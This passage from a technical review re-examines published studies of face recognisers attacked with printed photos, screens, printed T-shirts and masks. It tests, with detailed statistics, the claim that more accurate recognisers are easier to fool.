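The comparison between ISV and the GMM comes closest, among these early studies, to changing only one thing. The result fits the idea that ignoring the circumstances of a picture also makes a recogniser easier to fool. But the 1.1-point difference is about four attack videos out of 400, far too few to confirm it. GJet and LGBPHS differ in how they summarise the filters' output and how they compare faces, so accuracy is only one possible reason for their larger gap.

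In 2014, the correlation was therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but not an established finding. The attacks were also limited to photos and videos shown to one type of low-resolution webcam. Such a webcam loses much of the fine detail that might distinguish a print or a screen from skin, so the tests were unlikely to reveal whether a recogniser could use that detail.

Chingovska and colleagues also combined each recogniser with three attack detectors. One used the texture of single frames, another used changes in texture over time, and the third measured whether the face and the background moved together, as they do when someone holds up a photograph. Attack acceptance fell to 6% or less for all four systems, even when the researchers set thresholds without considering attacks. ISV, the most accurate recogniser on its own, now had the lowest combined error, between 0.8% and 2.7%, however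 much weight the researchers gave to attacks. On this dataset, choosing the most accurate recogniser did not mean accepting a less secure system, although the researchers tested the detectors on the same kinds of photo and video used to train them.

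## The 2017 comparison of deep networks with older systems

Deep networks had largely replaced the recognisers of the TABULA RASA years by the time researchers tested whether more accurate networks were also more vulnerable. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, published in *IET Biometrics* in 2017, Mohammadi and colleagues at the Idiap institute compared three deep networks with an older statistical method and a commercial product. They concluded that the more accurate a system is, the more vulnerable it is to attack.

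In most of the comparisons, the more accurate system accepted more attacks. But the largest gap appeared at a threshold where the older method rejected almost half of its legitimate users. At a more usable threshold, most of the gap between that method and the deep networks disappears after accounting for rejected users.

### The five systems

The three networks were VGG-Face, from the University of Oxford, and the newer LightCNN and FaceNet. Google had not released its own trained FaceNet network, so the researchers used an open-source version by David Sandberg. VGG-Face describes a face with 4,096 numbers, LightCNN with 256 and FaceNet with 128.

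The older method, inter-session variability (ISV) modelling, was the only system the researchers trained themselves. They used 7,881 images of 37 men from MOBIO, the collection of phone recordings. The networks had learned from millions of images of thousands of people, so a difference between ISV and the networks could come from the amount of training data as easily as from the method.

The fifth system was Rank One Computing's ROC-SDK, one of the better commercial software packages of its time. It stores each face in 144 bytes, but the company keeps the method secret. ROC-SDK finds the face in the full video frame itself, whereas the researchers located the eyes and cropped the image for the other four systems.

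### Accuracy on ordinary faces

The researchers first measured accuracy without attacks on MOBIO, using 24 men to set the thresholds and 38 other men for the results. FaceNet was by far the most accurate and made almost no errors, whether the threshold favoured rejecting impostors or accepting genuine users. At most thresholds, the other two networks also did better than ISV and ROC-SDK.

VGG-Face's ranking was less stable than this suggests. On the 24 development men, it did worse than both ISV and ROC-SDK at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, but on the 38 test men it did much better than either. MOBIO was recorded at six sites, and each group of men came from two of them, so differences between sites may explain the change. A few dozen people were too few to settle the ranking.

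ROC-SDK, by contrast, gave some genuine users scores as low as those of impostors. When the researchers chose thresholds mainly to avoid rejecting genuine users, they had to set ROC-SDK's threshold so low that it accepted almost everyone.

### Three sets of attacks

The attacks came from three public datasets of printed photos and screens.

| Dataset | People in the test | Attack images in the test | Cameras under attack | Attacks |
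|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY-ATTACK (2012) | 20 | 400 | Laptop | Printed photos; photos and videos on a phone or tablet |
| MSU-MFSD (2015) | 15 | 900 | Laptop and phone | Printed photos; videos on a phone or tablet |
| REPLAY-MOBILE (2016) | 12 | 1,920 | Tablet and phone | Printed photos; replays on a matt monitor |

For each system and dataset, the researchers set one threshold at the equal error rate (EER) and another at an FMR of 0.1%, using separate development groups of 10 to 16 people. They also merged the three datasets and set thresholds for the merged data. REPLAY-MOBILE supplies about 60% of the attack images and nearly 80% of the ordinary images in the merged test, so the merged results depend heavily on the 12 people in its test group.

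MSU-MFSD has no test of ordinary recognition, so the researchers devised one. They enrolled each person with frames from the laptop camera and used frames from the phone as probes. Changing cameras probably made the test harder for the weaker systems. At the EER threshold, ISV rejected 12.7% of genuine users and ROC-SDK 10.7%, while LightCNN and FaceNet rejected none. Because the attack videos came from both cameras, some attacks may have resembled the enrolment images more closely than the users' own probes did.

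### Results on the merged data

The table gives the results of Mohammadi and colleagues for all three datasets together. HTER is the average of FMR and the false non-match rate (FNMR).

| System | HTER at EER | FNMR at EER | Attack acceptance at EER | HTER at FMR 0.1% | FNMR at FMR 0.1% | Attack acceptance at FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.3% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 99.8% |
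| LightCNN | 1.2% | 1.4% | 99.8% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 99.6% |
| VGG-Face | 1.2% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 92.7% |
| ROC-SDK | 4.9% | 4.8% | 87.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 84.5% |
| ISV | 7.3% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 22.8% | 45.0% | 36.1% |

The three networks accepted more than nine in ten attacks at both thresholds, and on each dataset separately, which is strong evidence that accurate systems are vulnerable. The attacks needed only a picture of the person and a printer or screen.

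The evidence that vulnerability rises with accuracy is more mixed. At an FMR of 0.1%, the five systems rank in the same order by accuracy as by attack acceptance, which would happen by chance once in 120 times if the two were unrelated. At the EER threshold, ISV does not fit this pattern, because it was less accurate than ROC-SDK but accepted 6.6 percentage points more of the attacks. The rank correlation is still 0.87, and only four of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high.

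These odds are less impressive because some of the five systems are related. Three are convolutional networks, and they take the top three places in both rankings. The result could therefore reflect something these networks share other than their accuracy.

The differences among the three networks are sometimes tiny. Mohammadi and colleagues describe FaceNet as both the most accurate and the most vulnerable, but its attack acceptance rate is only 0.1 percentage points higher than LightCNN's at the EER threshold and 0.2 points higher at an FMR of 0.1%. These gaps amount to about three and six images out of 3,220.

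### Results on each dataset

ISV's exception at the EER threshold seems less important when the datasets are considered separately. On REPLAY-ATTACK and MSU-MFSD, ISV was both more accurate and more vulnerable than ROC-SDK, which fits the pattern. On REPLAY-MOBILE, ISV was less accurate, with an HTER of 7.9% against 3.8%, but accepted slightly more attacks, 92.0% against 91.5%. ISV was less accurate overall because REPLAY-MOBILE made up a large share of the merged data.

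Five systems form ten pairs, which gives 30 comparisons over three datasets. At the EER threshold, the more accurate system accepted more attacks in 24 of them. Five were ties in accuracy or attack acceptance, and the only exception was the half-point difference between ISV and ROC-SDK on REPLAY-MOBILE. At an FMR of 0.1%, 25 comparisons fit the pattern and five contradicted it, although the merged ranking at that threshold fit it perfectly. Four of the five exceptions were on REPLAY-ATTACK, where the HTERs of the three networks differed by no more than 0.2 points.

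The 30 comparisons aren't independent, since each system appears in 12 of them. But they do show that the trend's direction doesn't come only from merging the data.

The size of the trend depends more on how the researchers set the threshold. On MSU-MFSD, LightCNN accepted 93.4% of attacks at the EER threshold and 99.9% at an FMR of 0.1%. A fixed FMR can be the more lenient rule for an accurate system, as it was for the strong system in the earlier worked example. ROC-SDK's impostor and genuine scores overlapped, so the fixed FMR required a stricter threshold, and the share of attacks it accepted fell from 83.3% to 77.3%. Switching from the EER threshold to the fixed FMR therefore widened the gap between the two systems from about 10 percentage points to almost 23.

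### Allowing for rejected users

ISV accepted 36.1% of attacks, by far the lowest rate in the merged results, but it also rejected 45.0% of genuine users. Dividing the attack acceptance rate by the genuine acceptance rate shows how much of the trend remains after allowing for such rejections.

| System | Attack ÷ genuine acceptance at EER | Attack ÷ genuine acceptance at FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% |
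| LightCNN | 101% | 101% |
| VGG-Face | 99% | 96% |
| ROC-SDK | 92% | 91% |
| ISV | 99% | 66% |

At the EER threshold, the trend almost disappears. FaceNet accepted 5.5 points more of the attacks than ISV did, but the ratio differs by little more than one point. ISV and the three networks all accepted pictures of people about as often as the people themselves. Only ROC-SDK differs clearly from the others, and it is not the least accurate system at this threshold.

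More of the trend remains at an FMR of 0.1%. The gap between FaceNet and ISV shrinks from 64 points to 35, and the order stays the same except that LightCNN moves just ahead of FaceNet. Even without ISV, the ratios fall from about 100% for the two most accurate networks to 96% for VGG-Face and 91% for ROC-SDK.

ISV's low figure comes almost entirely from REPLAY-MOBILE. At an FMR of 0.1%, it accepted 14.8% of the attacks in that dataset, compared with 82.0% on REPLAY-ATTACK and 95.0% on MSU-MFSD. It also rejected 50.1% of REPLAY-MOBILE's genuine users, but this does not explain all of its resistance, because it accepted attacks at only about 30% of the rate at which it accepted genuine users. It must have scored many attacks somewhat lower than the genuine images, and the strict threshold fell between them. At the EER threshold, it accepted 92.0% of the same attacks and 94.5% of the users.

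Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that relatively low vulnerability went with an unacceptably high FNMR in their experiments and that a system like ISV at this setting would be useless in practice. That is a good reason not to count the 36.1% as evidence that a less accurate recogniser is safer, but they did not account for it in their conclusion about accuracy and vulnerability.

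Some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to telling a photograph from a face. In some of the images with VGG-Face's lowest attack scores, the researchers found that the software had mislocated the eyes, so the cropped face was tilted. They suggested poor light, shadows or reflections from glasses as causes. In another case, VGG-Face rejected both an attack on a woman in MSU-MFSD and the woman herself, while ISV rejected only the attack.

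### Accuracy compared with size

Comparing VGG-Face with LightCNN helps separate the effect of accuracy from that of network size. LightCNN has less than a tenth of VGG-Face's parameters, but it was at least as accurate on the merged attack datasets, with the same HTER at the EER threshold and a lower HTER at an FMR of 0.1%. It also accepted more attacks at both thresholds.

The difference in accuracy is much clearer on harder tests. *A Light CNN for Deep Face Representation with Noisy Labels* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2015) compared the two networks on IJB-A, a collection of photos and videos of 500 people. When one impostor in a thousand was accepted, LightCNN accepted 93.9% of genuine comparisons and VGG-Face 62.0%. Of these two networks, LightCNN was both more accurate and more vulnerable, although it has fewer parameters and would therefore count as less sophisticated by that measure.

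FaceNet is harder to place on the same scale because the name covers several networks. Mohammadi and colleagues give 7.5 million parameters for Google's design and Wu and colleagues give 140.7 million, but neither figure is for Sandberg's version. The original paper, *FaceNet* (2015), compared several designs and found that one performed about as well as another with 20 times as many parameters.

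Two things weaken the comparison between LightCNN and VGG-Face. First, LightCNN's thresholds were looser in practice, which may explain some of the extra attacks it accepted. On the merged test data, its FMR was 0.5% at the threshold meant to give 0.1%, while VGG-Face's rounded to zero. At the EER threshold, the rates were 1.0% for LightCNN and 0.3% for VGG-Face. Second, VGG-Face accepted more attacks than LightCNN on REPLAY-ATTACK at both thresholds.

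Training data also complicates the comparison. Wu and colleagues trained LightCNN on about 5 million images of 79,077 people, whereas VGG-Face's training set had 2.6 million images of only 2,622 people. The training images for both LightCNN and Sandberg's FaceNet came from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces from the web. The two networks that accepted the most attacks on the merged data therefore shared a source of training images that VGG-Face lacked. Those images can improve accuracy considerably. On difficult images of 675 people, further training on MS-Celeb-1M raised a nine-layer LightCNN's acceptance of genuine pairs from 63% to 78% at an FMR of 0.1%. Training on them might also have made both networks more likely to accept a photograph.

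Showing the same photographs to the three versions of LightCNN that Wu and colleagues trained on the same images would have been a better test of the effect of accuracy. The versions have 4.1, 5.6 and 12.6 million parameters and scored 97.97%, 98.80% and 99.33% respectively on the LFW benchmark. They differ in size as well as accuracy, but in far fewer ways than LightCNN and ISV do.

### ROC-SDK's missing templates

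ROC-SDK accepted the fewest attacks at the EER threshold on all three datasets. It also failed to produce a template for some images, so those images could not be compared. Mohammadi and colleagues suspected that the software rejects poor-quality images and that this might explain its lower vulnerability, but they could not check because the company does not disclose how the software works.

Such a quality check could lower attack acceptance without improving the recogniser's ability to distinguish faces from pictures. It would also reject some genuine users, so the product would look both less accurate and less vulnerable. If it rejected photographs more often than live faces, it would act as a crude form of presentation attack detection (PAD), and the ratio of attack to genuine acceptance would also fall. The paper does not report how many images of each kind ROC-SDK failed to process,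 so the size of this effect is unknown.

The trend at the EER threshold depends heavily on ROC-SDK. Without it, the accuracy and vulnerability rankings of the other four systems agree, except that LightCNN and VGG-Face tie in accuracy. However, the four systems' ratios all lie between 99% and 101%, so there is practically no difference in vulnerability for accuracy to explain. Including ROC-SDK widens the vulnerability gap, but the extra gap depends on a product whose inner workings nobody outside the company could examine.

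### Few people and many images

Mohammadi and colleagues tested thousands of attack images, but only 47 people appear in the three test groups. REPLAY-MOBILE's 1,920 attack images work out to ten frames from each of 192 videos, or 160 images per person. On MSU-MFSD, one person may account for nearly all of LightCNN's apparent resistance to attacks. At the EER threshold, the network accepted 93.3% of both the printed photos and the phone replays, and 93.7% of the tablet replays. The test group had 15 people, and 14/15 is 93.3%, so the simplest explanation is that the network rejected almost every attack on one person and accepted all the attacks on the other 14.

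The paper's 95% confidence intervals seem to ignore this grouping, since they are about as narrow as intervals for unrelated images would be. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) studied this problem for ordinary comparisons. In one example, they simulated two algorithms with the same true FMR of 10% and tested them on 50 people with five images each. Intervals that treated the comparisons as independent could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that one algorithm was worse.

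A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the effect on attack results. If each person contributes *m* images, and the outcomes for two images of the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor of

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and the confidence interval becomes √*D* times as wide. With 160 images per person and a correlation of only 0.1, *D* is 16.9 and the interval is about four times as wide. The published intervals for REPLAY-MOBILE at the EER threshold are 94.3–96.3% for VGG-Face and 90.7–93.2% for ISV, which look clearly different. Widened in this way, they become roughly 91–99% and 87–97%. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but the LightCNN example suggests that the true value can be much higher.

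ISV's fall to 14.8% on REPLAY-MOBILE is far too large for wider intervals to explain, but wider intervals do make it hard to rank systems that differ by two or three percentage points. Comparing two systems person by person would detect smaller differences, because both were tested on the same attacks, but the paper does not report attack acceptance for each person.

### What researchers made of the result

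The paper's published abstract is more cautious than its conclusion. In the abstract, Mohammadi and colleagues present the link between accuracy and vulnerability as an observation from previous experience, and the high vulnerability of deep networks as their own finding. Their data support that finding much better than they support the link. They also attributed the vulnerability to the networks' tolerance of differences between genuine images and attacks, but they did not vary that tolerance in their experiment.

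*Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (2019) tested VGG-Face and FaceNet on videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. FaceNet accepted 95.0% of the higher-quality swaps and VGG-Face 85.6%, which the paper calls consistent with the link found between accuracy and vulnerability to presentation attacks. This extends the result to a new kind of attack, but not to a new pair of networks. On the original videos, the EERs were 0.00% for FaceNet and 0.03% for VGG-Face, so the two networks differed by more than nine points in vulnerability but hardly at all in measured accuracy.

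## Photo, screen and clothing attacks on newer networks

The 2017 comparison ended with FaceNet. Researchers have since tested several newer networks with photos, screens and printed clothing. Most of these networks were trained with margin losses such as ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace. ArcFace usually accepts a clear picture of the target more than nine times in ten, much as FaceNet did. But most of these studies cover only one or two recognisers, and there seems to be no large test of many recognisers on the same flat attacks. Two small comparisons, of three and five systems, come closest, but neither clearly shows whether the more accurate systems are easier to fool.

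### Faces printed on T-shirts

In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) tested whether a face printed on a shirt can pass for the person shown. They generated 100 faces by computer, printed each on a white T-shirt, and photographed eight people wearing the shirts. At least two people wore each shirt, and each wearer was photographed in eight poses, which gave 1,608 attack images.

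Three face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. In most poses they also found the wearer's real face, which could make a real system take another picture or call for a human check. The researchers then gave the recognisers only the cropped shirt faces, so the recognisers' acceptance rates apply to attacks that have already got past the detector.

| System | Reference image | Attack acceptance at FMR 0.1% | Attack acceptance at FMR 1% |
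|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | The picture on the shirt | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| ArcFace | Other pictures of the same face | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Commercial system | The picture on the shirt | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Commercial system | Other pictures of the same face | 96.7% | 99.1% |

In their 2026 follow-up, Ibsen and colleagues repeated a figure of about 99%. The figure applies to attackers who have the exact image the system stores, for example from a stolen passport. Attackers with a different picture of the target did slightly worse.

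The people on the shirts do not exist, so the researchers took their genuine comparisons from FRGCv2, a collection of photographs of real people. The "other pictures" were computer-edited versions of each shirt face with a different age, pose, smile or lighting, and these may be easier or harder to match than real photographs. Dividing the attack acceptance rate by the genuine acceptance rate would therefore compare two very different sets of images.

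The 2026 study added a detection method that compares the position of the lowest face in the picture with the top of the person's body. The method separated the shirt attacks from 152 bona fide presentations without error. The study did not retest any recogniser.

The 2026 paper's remark that better recognisers are "more prone" to attack is almost identical to one in the 2022 paper. The earlier remark is based on three studies of photos and screens. Two are the comparisons by Chingovska's and Mohammadi's groups, and the third tested a single commercial product, VeriLook, which accepted every attack. *The Invisible Threat* (George and Marcel, 2025) also restates the 2017 conclusion, then addresses a different question. More papers now mention the pattern, but these add no new evidence for it.

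### The InsightFace case study

InsightFace is a popular open-source face recognition project that uses ArcFace. In 2023, in *Vulnerability of Open-source Face Recognition Systems to Blackbox Attacks*, Sadman, Hasan and colleagues tried three kinds of manipulated image on InsightFace's web demonstration and called one kind a presentation attack. They made these images with software, by turning a photo grey, blurring it, inverting its colours and raising the contrast, and did not print them or hold them up to a camera.

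They tested three such images. At the default threshold of 0.2, two matched the original photo, with scores of 0.34 and 0.30, and the third scored 0.07. The researchers counted a match as a failure, but recognisers are supposed to match altered photos of the same person, which is what these images were. The third image probably scored low because the filter had destroyed the likeness, not because InsightFace had detected the manipulation. The study used three images and no physical artefact, so it is very weak evidence of vulnerability, and it provides no evidence on whether vulnerability is linked to accuracy.

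### Three recognisers shown the same pictures

*Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (Fang, Damer and colleagues, 2021) reports both accuracy and attack acceptance for three networks: ArcFace, VGGFace2 (a successor to VGG-Face) and SphereFace, an earlier network that, like ArcFace, uses an angular loss. Forty-seven people filmed themselves at home on three days, with and without medical masks. The researchers printed frames from these videos, replayed the videos on tablets, and filmed the prints and screens with other tablets.

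The table shows the results at an FMR of 1%. In each condition, the target wears a medical mask in the attack picture only if genuine users wear one in their probes.

| Medical mask | System | EER | Genuine acceptance | Attack acceptance | Attack ÷ genuine acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ArcFace | 0.00% | 100% | 98.4% | 98% |
| None | VGGFace2 | 0.12% | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| None | SphereFace | 8.57% | 75.9% | 66.3% | 87% |
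| Probe only | ArcFace | 2.25% | 96.6% | 88.6% | 92% |
| Probe only | VGGFace2 | 2.29% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 96% |
| Probe only | SphereFace | 22.83% | 20.0% | 15.3% | 76% |
| Probe and reference | ArcFace | 1.00% | 99.0% | 94.2% | 95% |
| Probe and reference | VGGFace2 | 0.85% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 98% |
| Probe and reference | SphereFace | 13.13% | 59.3% | 47.7% | 80% |

SphereFace was the least accurate network in every condition and accepted the fewest attacks. Without medical masks, its attack acceptance rate was 32 percentage points lower than ArcFace's, but their ratios differed by only 11 points. So most of the difference in attack acceptance arose because SphereFace rejected so many genuine users, as ISV had in the 2017 study.

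The two accurate networks fit the pattern less well. VGGFace2 accepted more attacks than ArcFace in all three conditions, but it had the lower EER only when both images showed a mask. The differences in accuracy and vulnerability are small, so they are little evidence against a trend. Any trend in this study therefore depends on SphereFace.

SphereFace's results are also odd. Its accuracy on the LFW benchmark is 99.42%, close to ArcFace's 99.83%, yet here it rejected a quarter of people who were looking straight at the camera without a mask. Something in the test, perhaps how the software cropped the faces, may not have suited this network. That would have lowered its scores for both photographs and real people.

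### Ghost Attack

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, compared five recognisers on an attack that produces a much less complete likeness of the target. They used a nineteenth-century stage illusion to overlay a reflection of the target's face on another face, so the camera recorded a mixture of the two. The test covered 100 identities and 8,482 video frames. The underlying faces were pictures on a laptop screen because the researchers chose not to recruit live people.

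| System | Accepted as the target, FMR 5% | Accepted as the target, FMR 1% | All attack matches, FMR 5% | All attack matches, FMR 1% | FNMR at FMR 5% | FNMR at FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 0% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 0% | 0% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0.00% | 32.75% | 13.67% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% | 26.70% | 2.84% | 0% | 3.70% |
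| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.04% | 14.81% | 14.81% |

At both thresholds, buffalo_l had the highest rate of matches with the target. It is a newer network from the InsightFace project that uses the same loss as ArcFace. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe ArcFace as the most vulnerable because it accepted 32.75% of the frames at an FMR of 5%. But most of the accepted frames matched a third person whose face was not in the mixture, which does not help someone who wants to pass as a particular target.

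All these rates are far below those for printed photos. One reason is that many frames still matched the underlying face (between 37% and 62% at an FMR of 5%, depending on the recogniser). Another is that the frames ranged from no reflection to the strongest setting, so the rates average over weak and strong attacks.

These results are hard to relate to accuracy. The researchers measured FNMR by comparing each person's digital photo with a copy photographed from a screen, which is far easier than matching two separate photos of the same person. Most of the networks made no errors on this test, so it cannot rank them. The two nonzero rates, 14.81% and 3.70%, match 4 and 1 rejections out of 27, so the test may have included as few as 27 comparisons.

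Published scores on the harder IJB-C benchmark can substitute for the missing ranking for three of the networks. AdaFace scores highest, followed by ArcFace and then MagFace, and their rates of accepting the target at an FMR of 5% follow the same order. With only three systems, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka may have tested different versions from those that produced the published scores. Accuracy also probably doesn't explain the size of the differences, since ArcFace and MagFace are only 0.2 points apart on the benchmark, but ArcFace accepted the target 14 times as often.

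MagFace doesn't resist attacks simply by rejecting genuine users, since dividing the share of attacks it accepts by its genuine acceptance rate only raises that share from 0.47% to 0.55%. Fitzsimmons and Czajka credit its training, which ties the length of an embedding to the quality of the image. That is plausible, but if they compared MagFace's embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length, the training could have helped only by also changing the embeddings' directions.

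### Recognisers built on general models

Some researchers now build face recognisers from models that were not designed for faces. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026) reviews recognisers adapted from CLIP and DINO, two general vision models, and benchmarks of face recognition by multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Its own experiments use such models for a separate task, detecting presentation attacks and morphs.

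No published test seems to measure how often these models, when used as recognisers, accept a photo or screen showing the target. Their success as attack detectors does not settle this, because a model trained to spot a printed photo may still report a match when its only task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The papers on T-shirts, medical masks and Ghost Attack do not describe any of their recognisers as a transformer, so they give no evidence about that design either.

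### The ceiling effect

Acceptance rates for clear photographs are already so high that a trend with accuracy would be hard to detect, a problem known as a ceiling effect. In the test by Fang and colleagues, ArcFace accepted 98.4% of the attacks without medical masks, so a more accurate network could raise the rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. Each of the 47 participants accounts for about 2.1% of the attacks, so one person with unusually poor pictures could hide the whole increase.

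When a system already accepts nearly all attacks, its acceptance rate can hide a large rise in attack scores. The strong system in the earlier worked example accepts 99.98% of attacks at an FMR of 0.1%. Suppose developers improve it so that its average genuine score rises from 8 to 12 and its average attack score rises in proportion, from 6.67 to 10. The attack scores are then much further above the threshold, but the acceptance rate rises by less than 0.02 percentage points.

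Accuracy can reach a ceiling too. George and Marcel tested two networks that can compare ordinary enrolment photos with near-infrared images. Both accepted 100% of genuine users at an FMR of 0.1%, but on a benchmark that pairs frontal with profile views, one scored 96.8% and the other 91.8%. If both networks also recognise everyone in the attack test, their accuracy on that test is the same, so it cannot explain a difference in attack acceptance.

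Studies in which recognisers accept nearly 100% of attacks are therefore good evidence that accurate recognisers are vulnerable, but they cannot show whether vulnerability still increases as accuracy improves.

### Measurements that could reveal a trend

Researchers could avoid the ceiling by comparing scores directly instead of counting acceptances. One simple measure takes an attack and a genuine image of the same person at random and asks how often the attack scores higher:

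$$P=\Pr(\text{attack score}>\text{genuine score})$$

A value of 50% means that the recogniser scores the picture above the person as often as below, and a value near 0% means that it nearly always scores the person higher. *P* does not depend on a threshold. In the worked example, *P* is 36% for the weak system and 17% for the strong one, because the strong system better separates people from their photographs. If more accurate networks were worse at this separation, *P* would rise with accuracy. Fang and colleagues published histograms in which ArcFace's attack and genuine scores almost overlap, but they did not summarise them in a number that would make the three networks easy to compare.

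Stricter thresholds also help separate the systems. In the T-shirt study, with references other than the printed picture, the gap between ArcFace and the commercial system was 1.5 percentage points at an FMR of 1% and 4.0 points at 0.1%. An even lower FMR might widen the gap further. The researchers would also need to report how often genuine users are rejected at each threshold.

Another option is to weaken the attacks until recognisers accept only some of them. A near-infrared camera weakens some attacks because ordinary screens and inkjet prints often do not show up in its images. Laser prints do show up, and they produced the highest match scores of any attack in George and Marcel's examples. George and Marcel also found that a commercial attack detector missed 98% of laser-printed photos in the near-infrared test. Showing the same mixture of prints and screens to many recognisers could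 give acceptance rates well below 100%, leaving room for the recognisers to differ.

When a mask or something else makes attack pictures harder to match, the threshold should be set using genuine images with the same problem. Fang and colleagues tested attacks with pictures of people in medical masks. When they set the threshold using people without masks, ArcFace accepted 81.6% of these pictures and VGGFace2 accepted 71.5%, which would make ArcFace look clearly more vulnerable. When they set it using genuine users and impostors who wore masks, the rates were 88.6% and 90.2%. Only the threshold changed, while the attack pictures and enrolled references stayed the same.

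## Masks, make-up and imitated voices: attacks that only approximate the target

Printed photos and screens reproduce a picture of the target, and good recognisers accept nearly all of them. Masks and make-up are usually less exact. A mask maker may get the width of the nose wrong, and make-up can change the apparent shape of a face but not its bones.

More accurate recognisers might accept more photos but fewer masks. Recognisers improve partly by tolerating changes in lighting, pose and camera, which should help both kinds of attack. They also improve by telling similar people apart, which should make masks less effective, because an inexact mask looks like someone who merely resembles the target. The few studies that bear on this are small, and the two that compare several recognisers on the same masks have opposite results.

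### How the threshold affects the prediction

One way to measure a likeness is to ask how far its average score lies along the way from a stranger's to the target's own:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{average attack score}-\text{average impostor score}}{\text{average genuine score}-\text{average impostor score}}$$

An attack that scores no better than an ordinary impostor has a λ of 0, and one that scores like the target has a λ of 1. In the earlier worked example, the photograph had a λ of five-sixths with both systems. The prediction is therefore that λ falls for masks as recognisers improve.

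A fall in λ doesn't guarantee that fewer masks get in, however. Under the assumptions of the worked example, where impostor scores average 0 and genuine scores average *g*, the attack acceptance rate is

$$A_{\mathrm{FMR}}=1-\Phi(3.09-\lambda g),\qquad A_{\mathrm{EER}}=\Phi\bigl((\lambda-\tfrac{1}{2})\,g\bigr)$$

at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% and at the equal error rate (EER) respectively. Suppose a mask has a λ of 0.3 with both the weak system (*g* = 3) and the strong one (*g* = 8). At an FMR of 0.1%, the weak system accepts 1.4% of attacks and the strong one 25%. At the EER threshold, the weak system accepts 27% and the strong one 5%. The same likeness makes accuracy look dangerous under one rule and protective under the other.

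At the EER threshold, more accurate recognisers accept fewer attacks as long as λ stays below one half, even if λ does not fall as accuracy improves. At a fixed FMR, they accept fewer attacks only if λ falls faster than *g* rises. Most of the mask studies used the EER threshold.

### Rigid masks

Ibsen and colleagues reviewed three studies of 3D masks, including *Spoofing Attacks to 2D Face Recognition Systems with 3D Masks* (Erdogmus and Marcel, 2013). They report that most recognisers accepted more than 78% of the attacks. The exception was inter-session variability (ISV) modelling, which accepted 65.7%.

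The ISV figure comes from *Spoofing in 2D Face Recognition with 3D Masks and Anti-spoofing with Kinect* (Erdogmus and Marcel, 2013). That study tested no other recogniser, and its test set had masks of only five people, so a single mask could shift the result by up to 20 percentage points. The attack scores formed several separate peaks because some masks worked much better than others. The 65.7% therefore does not show that ISV resists masks better than other methods.

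Erdogmus and Marcel made a better comparison a year later, testing six recognisers on masks of 17 people, all worn by one attacker. They ordered the masks from a website that builds a 3D face from one frontal and two profile photos and prints it in hard resin. For each of three kinds of data, they compared an older method with a more accurate one.

| Data | Older method | EER | Mask acceptance | More accurate method | EER |
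|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Local binary patterns | 4.92% | 28.0% | ISV | 0.05% |
| Depth maps | Local binary patterns | 18.81% | 11.6% | ISV | 3.70% |
| 3D surfaces | Thin-plate splines | 13.28% | 16.6% | Iterative closest point | 3.99% |

Local binary patterns summarise fine texture, and a depth map records distance instead of brightness. The thin-plate method measures how a standard face must bend to fit each person's. Iterative closest point aligns two surfaces and measures the remaining gap between them.

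In all three rows, the more accurate method was more vulnerable to the masks. Erdogmus and Marcel had expected the reverse, since a system that easily lets in strangers should let in masks even more easily. Their explanation was that better methods cope with a wider range of changes in a person's appearance, so they also recognise a distorted copy of that person.

The choice of threshold doesn't easily account for this result. With local binary patterns on ordinary images, the two error rates correspond to a λ of about 0.32. If λ had been the same for the masks with ISV, its much lower EER would have reduced acceptance to about 12%. Acceptance was above 28%, which suggests that ISV placed the masks relatively closer to their targets. This calculation is rough because the masks varied too much for one normal distribution to describe them well.

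Acceptance of individual masks ranged from 0% to 98.4%, depending on the mask and the method, and this variation is a problem for the whole study. On ordinary images, ISV accepted mask 17 in 76% of attempts and local binary patterns in 4%, but on 3D surfaces the less accurate method accepted this mask more often. Some of the differences arose because a method had trouble recognising the real person. The thin-plate method accepted mask 5 in 4% of attempts, against 41% for iterative closest point, but it also rejected 33% of the real person's attempts, against 9%. Dividing each method's mask acceptance rate by its genuine acceptance rate still leaves 6% against 45%, so the difference in genuine rejections explains only a small part of the gap.

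Erdogmus and Marcel also tested local binary patterns on depth maps twice with the same 16 masks, changing only how they prepared the images. The company Morpho had printed the masks from 3D scans of the targets. When the software filled holes in the scanned surfaces and smoothed them, the method had an EER of 7.7% and accepted 76.9% of mask attacks. Without those steps, the EER was 17.6% and acceptance of mask attacks fell to 42.0%. The method accepted mask attacks about 83% as often as genuine attempts with those steps, and 51% as often without them.

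This is the closest the mask studies come to changing only a system's accuracy, and the result goes against the prediction. But smoothing may also have removed flaws that distinguished the masks from real faces. Cropping ordinary images of the same masks differently barely changed the EER (6.2% against 6.5%) but raised mask acceptance from 51% to 60%. Erdogmus and Marcel suggest that the difference in acceptance depended on whether the mask's edges showed in the picture. Evidently, image preparation can affect vulnerability in ways other than by changing accuracy.

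### Silicone masks on deep networks

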